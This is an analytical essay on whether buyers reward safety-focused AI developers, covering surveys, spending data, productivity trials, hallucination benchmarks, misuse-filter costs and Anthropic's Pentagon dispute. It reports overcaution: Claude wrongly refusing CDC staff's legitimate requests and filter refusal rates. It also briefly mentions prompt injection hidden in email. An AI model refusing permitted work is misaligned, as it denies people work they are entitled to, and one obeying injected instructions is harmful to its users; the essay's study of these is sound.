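A buyer can consider a requirement essential without using it to choose among the suppliers that meet it. Suppose a bank rejects any supplier that can't encrypt its data and record who has seen it. Three suppliers pass, and the bank picks the one whose model writes the best code. If asked in a survey how much security matters, the bank would truthfully rank it near the top, even though security didn't affect its choice among the three. A safety-focused developer would gain from such a requirement only if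 its rivals failed to meet it.

Buyers' trust doesn't necessarily benefit the safety-focused developer either. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy from existing suppliers where possible, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. This preference mostly helps Microsoft. About 80% were comfortable using models hosted directly by AI developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust in frontier developers generally, though, including OpenAI.

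Menlo has since put more weight on capability. The technical leaders it surveyed in mid-2025 chose suppliers for their performance, according to BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025). In November 2026 Menlo summed up the market as "money follows capability". Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic and would presumably like to report that buyers choose suppliers for safety, so its emphasis on capability is more credible.

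### What their payments suggest

Payments are better evidence than survey answers because they cost the buyer money. But every purchase combines the model's abilities, price, data rules and maker's reputation, so it is hard to tell which of them led the customer to buy.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Kharazian called it the best-performing model on the market, but after a month it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. It cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* took the slow sales as a sign that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. Some companies have since made cheaper models the default for their staff.

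Anthropic also told Fable's users that it would keep their data for 30 days. Kitson reports that Kharazian blamed both the price and the data rules for the model's difficulties, and Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter. These accounts fit what buyers say about privacy. But Fable had both a high price and a data retention rule, so its sales can't show how much each mattered.

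Businesses clearly consider more than price when they choose an AI supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian considered the two companies' coding tools roughly comparable and noted that OpenAI's was cheaper. Anthropic was also limiting customers' usage because it was short of computing power. Companies normally buy the cheaper of two similar products, particularly if the more expensive one is rationed.

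Kharazian's tentative explanation was that Anthropic had become "cool". He mentioned that, after the backlash over OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense, the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had said they were using Claude. He compared the choice of a model to the color of a message bubble on an iPhone, which shows other people what kind of phone you have.

This is probably the best evidence for the safety claim in the payment data, since Anthropic's reputation for caution may be part of what made it fashionable. But the argument assumes that the two coding tools are equally good. Kharazian based that assumption on benchmarks, and programmers who preferred Claude Code may have noticed differences that the benchmarks missed. Fashion is also a weak incentive for expensive precautions, because customers who buy an image of responsibility will keep buying as long as the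 image lasts, whether or not the developer takes the precautions.

Reputation does not easily explain the rapid swings in market share. Anthropic's share of token spending on Ramp rose by nine points in the four weeks to October 23, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's attitude to safety changed that much in a month. Price explains part of the swing. The average price that businesses paid per token fell by 42% for OpenAI's models and 16% for Anthropic's, so OpenAI's share of the money fell much further than its share of the tokens. Kitson concludes that companies regularly switch suppliers in response to the latest model releases.

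### Safety or coding?

In its prospectus, Anthropic claims only that its "safety-focused positioning" may draw companies to it. That is plausible, and the surveys on security give it some support, but coding ability explains more of what buyers have done.

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Menlo estimates that companies' annual spending on AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Anthropic was an early leader in code generation, with 42% of the market in mid-2025, twice OpenAI's 21%, according to Menlo figures in Heise's *Changing of the guard*. Menlo dates Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic had been talking about safety since 2021, so if safety had been the main attraction, the rise should probably have started earlier.

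The a16z survey supports the same conclusion, even though it left out coding start-ups. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where technology chiefs said they had adopted Claude because it had improved quickly. OpenAI led in general chatbots and searching a company's own documents. Companies also mostly used OpenAI for customer support, where one might expect them to prefer the more careful developer because a chatbot that talks to the public can embarrass its owner or give illegal advice.

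The two explanations also predict different results across industries. Anthropic should do best among software companies if coding attracts customers, and in closely regulated industries where mistakes are dangerous, such as healthcare, if safety does. In March, Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reported that Anthropic led OpenAI by 63% to 54% in the information sector, which includes software. Anthropic also led by 52% to 46% in finance and by 47% to 44% in professional services. OpenAI led in every other sector, including healthcare.

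Only the finance result fits both explanations, because banks are heavily regulated and also employ many programmers. The healthcare result seems to suggest that safety is not the main attraction. These figures predate Ramp's change of method, though, and most healthcare businesses on Ramp are probably small practices with no team to compare suppliers' safety records.

Investors may influence AI purchases more than either coding or safety does. In the same month, 80% of venture-backed companies on Ramp paid for AI, compared with 64% of those backed by private equity and 45% of the rest. Among venture-backed companies, 66% paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI, although OpenAI still led overall. Ramp thinks venture capitalists spread AI by instructing the companies they own to use it, by arranging bulk deals and through a general expectation that founders will use the latest tools. Some start-ups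 may therefore have bought Claude because their investor had negotiated a discount.

SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, is a useful comparison because it doesn't sell itself on safety. In October, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid for it, up 2.2 points in a month, twice Anthropic's gain. Kharazian thinks it could become "the next Anthropic". Like Anthropic, it started with a coding tool and then added a popular general-purpose agent. It also has enormous computing power.

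SpaceXAI's growth shows that a developer can win business customers quickly without a reputation for caution. But many of its new customers are probably just trying it out. It still has only about a seventh as many customers on Ramp as Anthropic, and its share of token spending fell from 2.5% to 2.2% in the four weeks to October 23. Its growth also doesn't rule out that safety helped Anthropic win some of its customers.

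A better test would compare two ways of buying Claude. Programmers who use Cursor or GitHub Copilot can pick Claude from a menu of models and switch in seconds if another writes better code. A company that signs a contract with Anthropic has more reason to consider what kind of supplier Anthropic is. If Claude did much better in direct contracts than on the menus, reputation would be a more likely explanation for its success. The comparison would have to allow for Claude Code, which Anthropic sells under its own name. The makers of Cursor and Copilot already have data on which models their users pick.

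## Controlled tests: do the products work, and does safety show in them?

Unlike purchase records, a controlled test can separate how well a model works from how buyers feel about its maker, because the tester decides what changes and what stays the same. But good controlled tests take time and money, so buyers often rely on other evidence. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

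| Evidence | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The product claim, for one task | The developer chooses the task and can show its best attempt |
| Benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) | The product claim, and the safety claim if the benchmark counts harmful errors | The tasks may differ from the buyer's work, and developers may train for them |
| Customer's pilot | The product claim at one company | Enthusiasts volunteer, and they often estimate their own gains |
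| Randomized trial in real work | The product claim, including how much of a gain the tool caused | The models are often out of date by the time the results appear |
| Use in production | The product claim at scale | Staff may use a tool because their managers count how often they do |
| Renewal at full price | The product claim, and the business claim if the price covers the developer's costs | Leaving may be expensive, or the buyer may have other reasons to stay or go |

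The order reflects how much the buyer has at stake. A randomized trial is better than a renewal for finding out whether the tool caused an improvement, because chance decides who gets the tool. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use and have nothing to renew, so its net revenue retention is the closest equivalent to a renewal rate.

As with sales, none of this evidence supports the safety claim unless safety affected what the customer or tester was judging.

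Pilot results often overstate a product's benefits. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) describes a five-month pilot of Claude Code with 500 participants. Of the developers who answered its surveys, 89.4% thought the tool made engineering more efficient, and 50.9% of the feedback expressed high trust in its output. But the six surveys drew only 405 of a possible 3,000 replies, and people who had given up on the tool were presumably less likely to reply. Coding also takes up only 30% to 40% of the time on a software project, so a tool that halved coding time would shorten the project by 15% to 20%.

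Heavy use in production can be just as misleading. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required each of about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Of these queries, 31% were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, mostly because staff sent fewer useless ones, and its sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. A developer that charged per query would have lost revenue while its customer's sales improved.

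### Programmers with and without AI

The first trials of AI coding tools found large gains on small tasks. GitHub's researchers asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server, and those with its Copilot tool finished 55% faster, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that later field experiments at three companies, with 4,867 programmers, found a 26% increase in completed tasks. Less experienced programmers gained more. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current tools can carry out whole tasks rather than suggest a few lines at a time.

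METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the same programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

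| Programmers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable because so many programmers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it.

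If a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time needed for two of them but make no difference to the rest, AI would save 10% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the study, METR will find that AI saves no time. So the real gains were probably larger than the estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Even 12% is far below the eight- to tenfold speedup that AIG reported for underwriting.

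The programmers' reluctance is evidence that the products work. A growing share said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even for the $50 an hour METR was offering. Turning down money is stronger evidence of a tool's value than praise in a survey. But METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off.

Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large. Its own staff, who presumably remembered the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The 1.3 estimate is for a month when that trial was finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down, though the survey asked about value rather than time.

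Microsoft has much more data on what programmers produce. In early 2026 its engineers could use two command-line AI agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the latter from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared engineers who used either tool in the week after January 5 with colleagues who never used them. The early users merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes accepted into shared code) than they otherwise would have. The gain hadn't clearly faded by the end of the four-month study.

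Microsoft didn't assign the tools at random, so the early users may have differed from their colleagues in ways that affected the result. To check their method, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the tools had been rolled out in October 2025 and found almost no effect. This check makes the 24% figure more believable but can't rule out that early users happened to start busier projects in January.

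The same study found a smaller gain for Anthropic's Claude Code than for Copilot CLI. Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code than in weeks when they used neither tool, and 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. The authors acknowledge that they work for Microsoft, which owns Copilot. Microsoft had also given Claude Code only to certain divisions and individuals, whose work may have produced fewer pull requests. And because Copilot offers Claude among its models, some of the engineers who did better with Copilot may have been using Claude. The result is therefore weak evidence about which developer has the better model.

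Shortly after the study ended on April 29, Microsoft told staff that it would withdraw most engineers' Claude Code licenses within about a month and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. This is weaker evidence against Claude Code than the loss of a large customer would normally be, because Microsoft had an obvious reason to prefer its own tool even if Claude Code was better.

Merged code still needs more work before a company can sell it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The number of apps grew, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. Customers who pay by the amount of text are billed for the coding activity, so their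 spending on AI can grow much faster than what they get out of it.

Evidence from AI companies' own production work is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Epoch AI examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. But three AI models supplied the time estimates, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one.

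### Customer service and sales

Some of the largest workplace trials are in customer service, where companies can check whether faster work also solves the customer's problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novices 34% more. A revised version, with 5,172 agents, puts the average gain at 15% and adds that the most skilled agents' quality fell slightly.

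The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has since run two randomized trials on its Taobao marketplace. In early 2024 it gave about half of 5,940 fairly new customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9%, but cut the length of whole chats by only 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The agents used the assistant in only about a fifth of their chats, and the estimated effect of using it was roughly four times the effect of having access. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

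In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that could handle standard requests on its own under a human worker's supervision. The trial involved 647 workers and about 681,000 chats, of which only 5.8% were suitable for the AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that the suitable chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points.

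Human supervision did not always make up for the AI's failures. When the AI couldn't solve a problem, a worker could take over without any loss of quality. But when monitoring software called a worker in because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats that humans had handled throughout, and the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. The workers seemed to put less effort into these chats. Workers who stepped in before the software prompted them did better. If a company relies on human oversight to make an unreliable model safe, its staff may therefore step in too late.

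Alibaba employees helped write both papers. The models are more than two years old, so current systems would presumably do better. The mixed results are still useful, because a pilot that measured only speed would have missed the fall in ratings.

A trial of seven uses of AI at a large online retailer, described in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), comes closer to measuring profit. Eve, in *An online retailer added generative AI to seven jobs*, reports that a chatbot for questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%, and a tool that rewrote customers' search terms raised them by 2.9%. AI-written advertisement titles had no detectable effect. So whether the product claim is true can depend on the use, even within one company. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which Benaich cites, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI, but only 37% thought it had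 improved operating profit at all.

These trials are good evidence that many AI products work. They don't suggest that a company must be safety-focused to make a useful one, since Alibaba built its assistant on its own Qwen models.

### Which models admit that they don't know?

AI seems least dependable when people use it to find things out. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 employees of a multinational industrial company did three kinds of work, with or without AI. AI made them faster at all three. It also improved the quality of their work when they were organizing existing knowledge or creating something new, but lowered it when they were gathering knowledge. Customers have good reason to pay for everyday reliability in gathering knowledge, so a safety-focused developer ought to have an advantage here.

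Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business, and allows them to decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that the rate in late October 2026 was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with a safety mission, but their models guessed at least half the time. The two models from Google, which started as a search engine, were the most cautious of the four.

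A low guessing rate isn't much use by itself, because a model with little knowledge can achieve one by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate in the current ranking. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't count refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and also answers the most questions correctly, 79%.

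If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, these two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon guesses on only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, so it can't give wrong answers to more than about 4% of all questions.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a cautious model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 24 wrong, while Fable 5.2 gets 790 right and 120 wrong, Fable provides 390 more correct answers and 96 more wrong ones. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Programmers might accept that exchange because they can often run code to see whether it fails, but a law firm that could end up citing an invented case probably shouldn't.

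Anthropic's advantage on this test used to be caution. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it guessed less, while the OpenAI and xAI models ranked behind it relied more on getting answers right. The top model has since changed several times. In later Artificial Analysis rankings, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by 33 points to 26, and GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads, mainly because it knows more. The firm has since changed the questions, so scores from different versions aren't comparable, but the change in why Claude leads is hard to reconcile with a lasting advantage in caution.

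Safety research may still affect reliability. A model's guessing rate partly reflects its developer's choice about how often it should decline to answer, and it can vary with the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort in October and is about 4% at medium effort in the current ranking. Anthropic could presumably make Claude decline more often if it thought customers wanted that.

Factual questions also test only a small part of reliability. A company that lets an agent read its email needs the agent to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message, and a model that declines questions it can't answer could still follow those instructions. Some newer benchmarks are closer to real work. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication.

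The best evidence would come from errors in customers' own work, but outsiders can rarely see that evidence. Strauss and colleagues noted in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered people using its app but not businesses using its API. Anthropic's published Clio findings therefore left out many of the customers whose experience would matter most to the safety claim.

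### What misuse filters cost

Anthropic developed constitutional classifiers, which are filters designed to stop people from getting dangerous help from Claude, such as help with chemical weapons. Their purpose is to prevent catastrophe rather than serve the customer, so their drawbacks are a fairly clear example of what a safety measure takes away from a product. Anthropic has published figures on these drawbacks for two versions.

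The first version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic reports that the second version adds only about 1% to the computing power needed.

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe that uses very little compute examines Claude's internal activity in every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. If, for example, a full check adds 25% to the compute needed for an answer and the probe sends on 2% of exchanges, the full checks add an average of 0.5%, plus the small amount the probe uses.

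| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Extra refusals in the Claude.ai sample | 0.38 points | Not reported |
| Refusals in production traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |

On a like-for-like comparison, the new system reduced refusals by about a third. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic during the first week after deployment, and the figures that OwnYourAI reproduces from the paper give 0.073% for the older design. Comparing the new rate with the original estimate of 0.38 points would exaggerate the reduction to almost 90%, and that estimate rested on only about 19 extra refusals. Some of the refusals in production were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals would be lower still.

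The saving in computing power is much larger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction, but this compares the final system with a design from partway through the project that used more computing power than the first version. OwnYourAI's figures imply a reduction of about 29-fold from the first version. That would cut the original 23.7% overhead to 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

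Suppose that serving customers without filters would have cost Anthropic $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of what it spent on computing. The first version of the filters would have added about $1.2 billion, twice the company's operating loss for the quarter. The second would have added about $50 million.

This is good evidence that research can make a safety measure much cheaper to run, so current safety costs don't reliably predict future ones. Anthropic's sales are also weaker evidence for the safety claim as a result, because most customers will never notice a filter that adds 1% to computing costs and refuses one request in 2,000.

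A few customers may notice the refusals even if the average rate is low. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of traffic that concerned biology or chemistry, the rate there would be 5%. A drug company could find that intolerable, even if a bank saw no refusals. The published figures also leave out the cost of developing the filters and of any delay to a release while Anthropic improves them.

Customers may lose some quality or productivity when they use certain controls, such as restricting what an AI agent can do without permission. Researchers at Harvard Business School have registered an experiment, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, on how the design and governance of AI agents affect quality and productivity at a large company. It should help show how large those losses are, but not how much a buyer would pay for a safer supplier.

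### How to test whether buyers will pay

None of these trials varied the supplier's safety while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did could settle much of the argument about the safety claim. A seller would offer businesses the same model at the same price, speed and terms, and randomly choose which of them also received evidence about safety. The seller would then record which businesses signed a contract and how much they spent over the following year. The evidence would have to be true, so the experiment would vary only whether buyers saw it.

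It would be important to test two kinds of evidence separately: an independent report on false answers and data leaks, and an audit of precautions against engineered pandemics. Buyers might respond to the audit only because they took it as a sign of careful engineering, as the economic models allow. Giving some buyers both documents would help to distinguish the two motives. Imagine these shares of buyers signing a contract:

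| | No audit of catastrophe precautions | Audit of catastrophe precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No reliability report | 20% | 25% |
| Reliability report | 28% | 28% |

In this example, 5% of buyers choose the product because of the audit when they know nothing about its reliability, but none do when they have the reliability report. Those buyers were apparently using the audit to judge the product, so a rival with better evidence of reliability could win them over. It would be much better news for a safety-focused developer if the audit still raised sales among buyers who had the reliability report.

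The seller could also vary the discount to estimate how much the audit is worth to buyers. If a 10% discount won as many extra contracts as the audit, the audit would be worth about 10% of the price to these buyers. The developer could then compare that with the cost of its precautions. A survey with imaginary offers would be cheaper, but respondents could claim to value safety without having to pay for it.

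The main practical problem is finding enough buyers. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,200 buyers, and telling the two motives apart in the example would take more than 9,000. Anthropic has about 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, so it would struggle to run the full experiment on new customers of that size. It could more easily run it on small businesses, or a cloud company that sells several developers' models could run it for all of them. But small businesses supply little of the revenue, and a florist might respond to a safety audit differently than a bank would.

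## When a safety decision cost or won business

No AI developer has published an experiment like that one, but several have made safety decisions that their customers and investors could react to. Economists would treat these as natural experiments, which are changes whose effects researchers can study without having caused them. But other things usually change at the same time. A developer's sales may rise after it turns down a customer, but they might have risen anyway.

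### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways the company forbids to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years and gave the company a Top Secret clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

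In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that lawmakers had not anticipated how much AI could find out about Americans when they wrote surveillance law. The refusal therefore involved both everyday reliability, since a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill the buyer's own troops, and harm to outsiders, since the people under surveillance would mostly have no part in the sale.

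On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

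The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began cutting off Claude.

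Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order and one of the designations on March 26. She ruled against the government in August, finding that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. An appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend the other designation in April, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, and upheld it by two votes to one in September.

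*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. MeriTalk explained in the spring, when the two courts first disagreed, that contractors can still use Claude for other work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the military has installed it. But the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude beforehand to refuse certain tasks. That fear could apply to any developer that trains its models to act on values. Even if Anthropic won its case, a buyer who wants no limits would still have a reason to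 prefer a developer with no objections.

### What the refusal cost

The known losses are small. The Pentagon canceled the agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). That is only slightly more than Anthropic's average daily sales in the third quarter. One business partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract also replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

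The larger losses were forecasts. At a March 10 hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company, and that a financial services firm had paused talks over a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reported. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the company had expected hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone. He thought the total loss could reach "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

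Anthropic gave these figures while asking a court for emergency protection, so it had reason to emphasize the worst case. The appeals judges were less alarmed, describing in April "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Nobody found out who was right, because Lin blocked the wider ban after less than a month. Anthropic also hasn't published how many of the 100 worried customers left.

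The decision still looks like a sacrifice given what Amodei knew at the time. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $14 billion in February, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, so losing $3 billion would have cost the company more than a fifth of it. That loss seems less frightening now only because Anthropic's sales have since grown so much. Amodei must also have known he was risking more than one contract, since Hegseth had told him what would happen.

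Investors worried too, and some contacted the company about the government's actions. But any damage didn't last long enough to show in Anthropic's fundraising. Its valuation was $380 billion in February, according to Dubach, and $965 billion after it raised another $65 billion in May. Investors might have paid even more without the dispute.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the fight could seriously damage its reputation however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In its brief, Anthropic said the surviving designation could also lead a council of federal agencies to consider excluding the company from the whole government's supply chain.

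It is unclear how much of this Anthropic could have avoided by refusing quietly. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin thought it plausible that officials would have made a deal after publicly punishing the company. If she is right, a developer that keeps its objections private might lose only a contract. But private objections do little for the "race to the top", because rivals and the public never learn of them.

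The refusal's effect on safety is also uncertain. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's AI for them. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon moved to a supplier with weaker limits. As rivals, though, he and OpenAI had obvious reasons to disagree about how strong those safeguards were.

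### Did the refusal win customers?

Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, from about $14 billion to $47 billion. The refusal may have contributed to that growth. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, thought the backlash against OpenAI's Pentagon agreement had helped make Claude fashionable.

The dates don't support this very well. Ramp's figures show that businesses were already moving to Anthropic in January. Kharazian was trying to explain Anthropic's 70% success rate against OpenAI among first-time buyers in February, but Amodei didn't refuse the Pentagon's terms until February 26. Newspapers had been covering the argument since January, so some buyers may have known about it, but hardly any could have been responding to the refusal itself.

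Anthropic also released new models that spring, and on April 7, less than six weeks after the refusal, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful yet. New models normally have a large effect on its sales. Most of its revenue comes from a small number of companies that run Claude all day, mainly to write software, and they are unlikely to have multiplied their spending because they approved of Amodei's stand.

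The refusal could still have paid for itself without noticeably changing the totals. If it attracted a million individual subscribers at $20 a month, they would bring in $240 million a year. That is more than twice the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement, but less than 1% of the $33 billion increase in run-rate revenue.

Anthropic could probably tell from its own records whether refusing the Pentagon won it business. If, for example, 1,000 businesses a day were signing up in mid-February and 1,500 a day in the first week of March, with no new product or discount in between, the refusal would be the most likely explanation. The company could then check whether those customers stayed and how much they spent. It has not published such figures, and there is no direct public evidence that the refusal won it any business contract.

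The government's behavior suggests that it cared more about capability than about its quarrel with Anthropic. By mid-April, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing how to work together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use it. Lin's injunction had made this legally easier, but it didn't require any agency to use the model. This is good evidence for the product claim, because the government still wanted Anthropic's best product after calling the company a threat to national security.

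### Products held back or sold on stricter terms

Anthropic chose not to put Mythos Preview on general sale and instead offered it to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity through Project Glasswing. The safety argument is that a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so defenders should have time to fix the flaws first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the program from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

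Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it was restricting sales when it had the least competition and could have charged the most. Nobody has published an estimate of the lost revenue. For example, if 1,000 companies would each have paid $1 million for six months' access, and Anthropic sold to only 200 of them, it would have given up $800 million. The real figure could be far higher or lower.

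Two things probably reduced the cost. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve such a model to everyone who wanted it. The program also brought the company closer to governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which could become large customers, though Anthropic gave national security customers some of this help for free. But it could have earned much of the same attention by selling Mythos openly, because people were mainly impressed by what the model could do.

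Ordinary safeguards can also hinder customers who have good reasons for asking dangerous-sounding questions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which wrongly refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The financial cost was presumably tiny, but government lawyers repeatedly used the incident against Anthropic in the Pentagon case.

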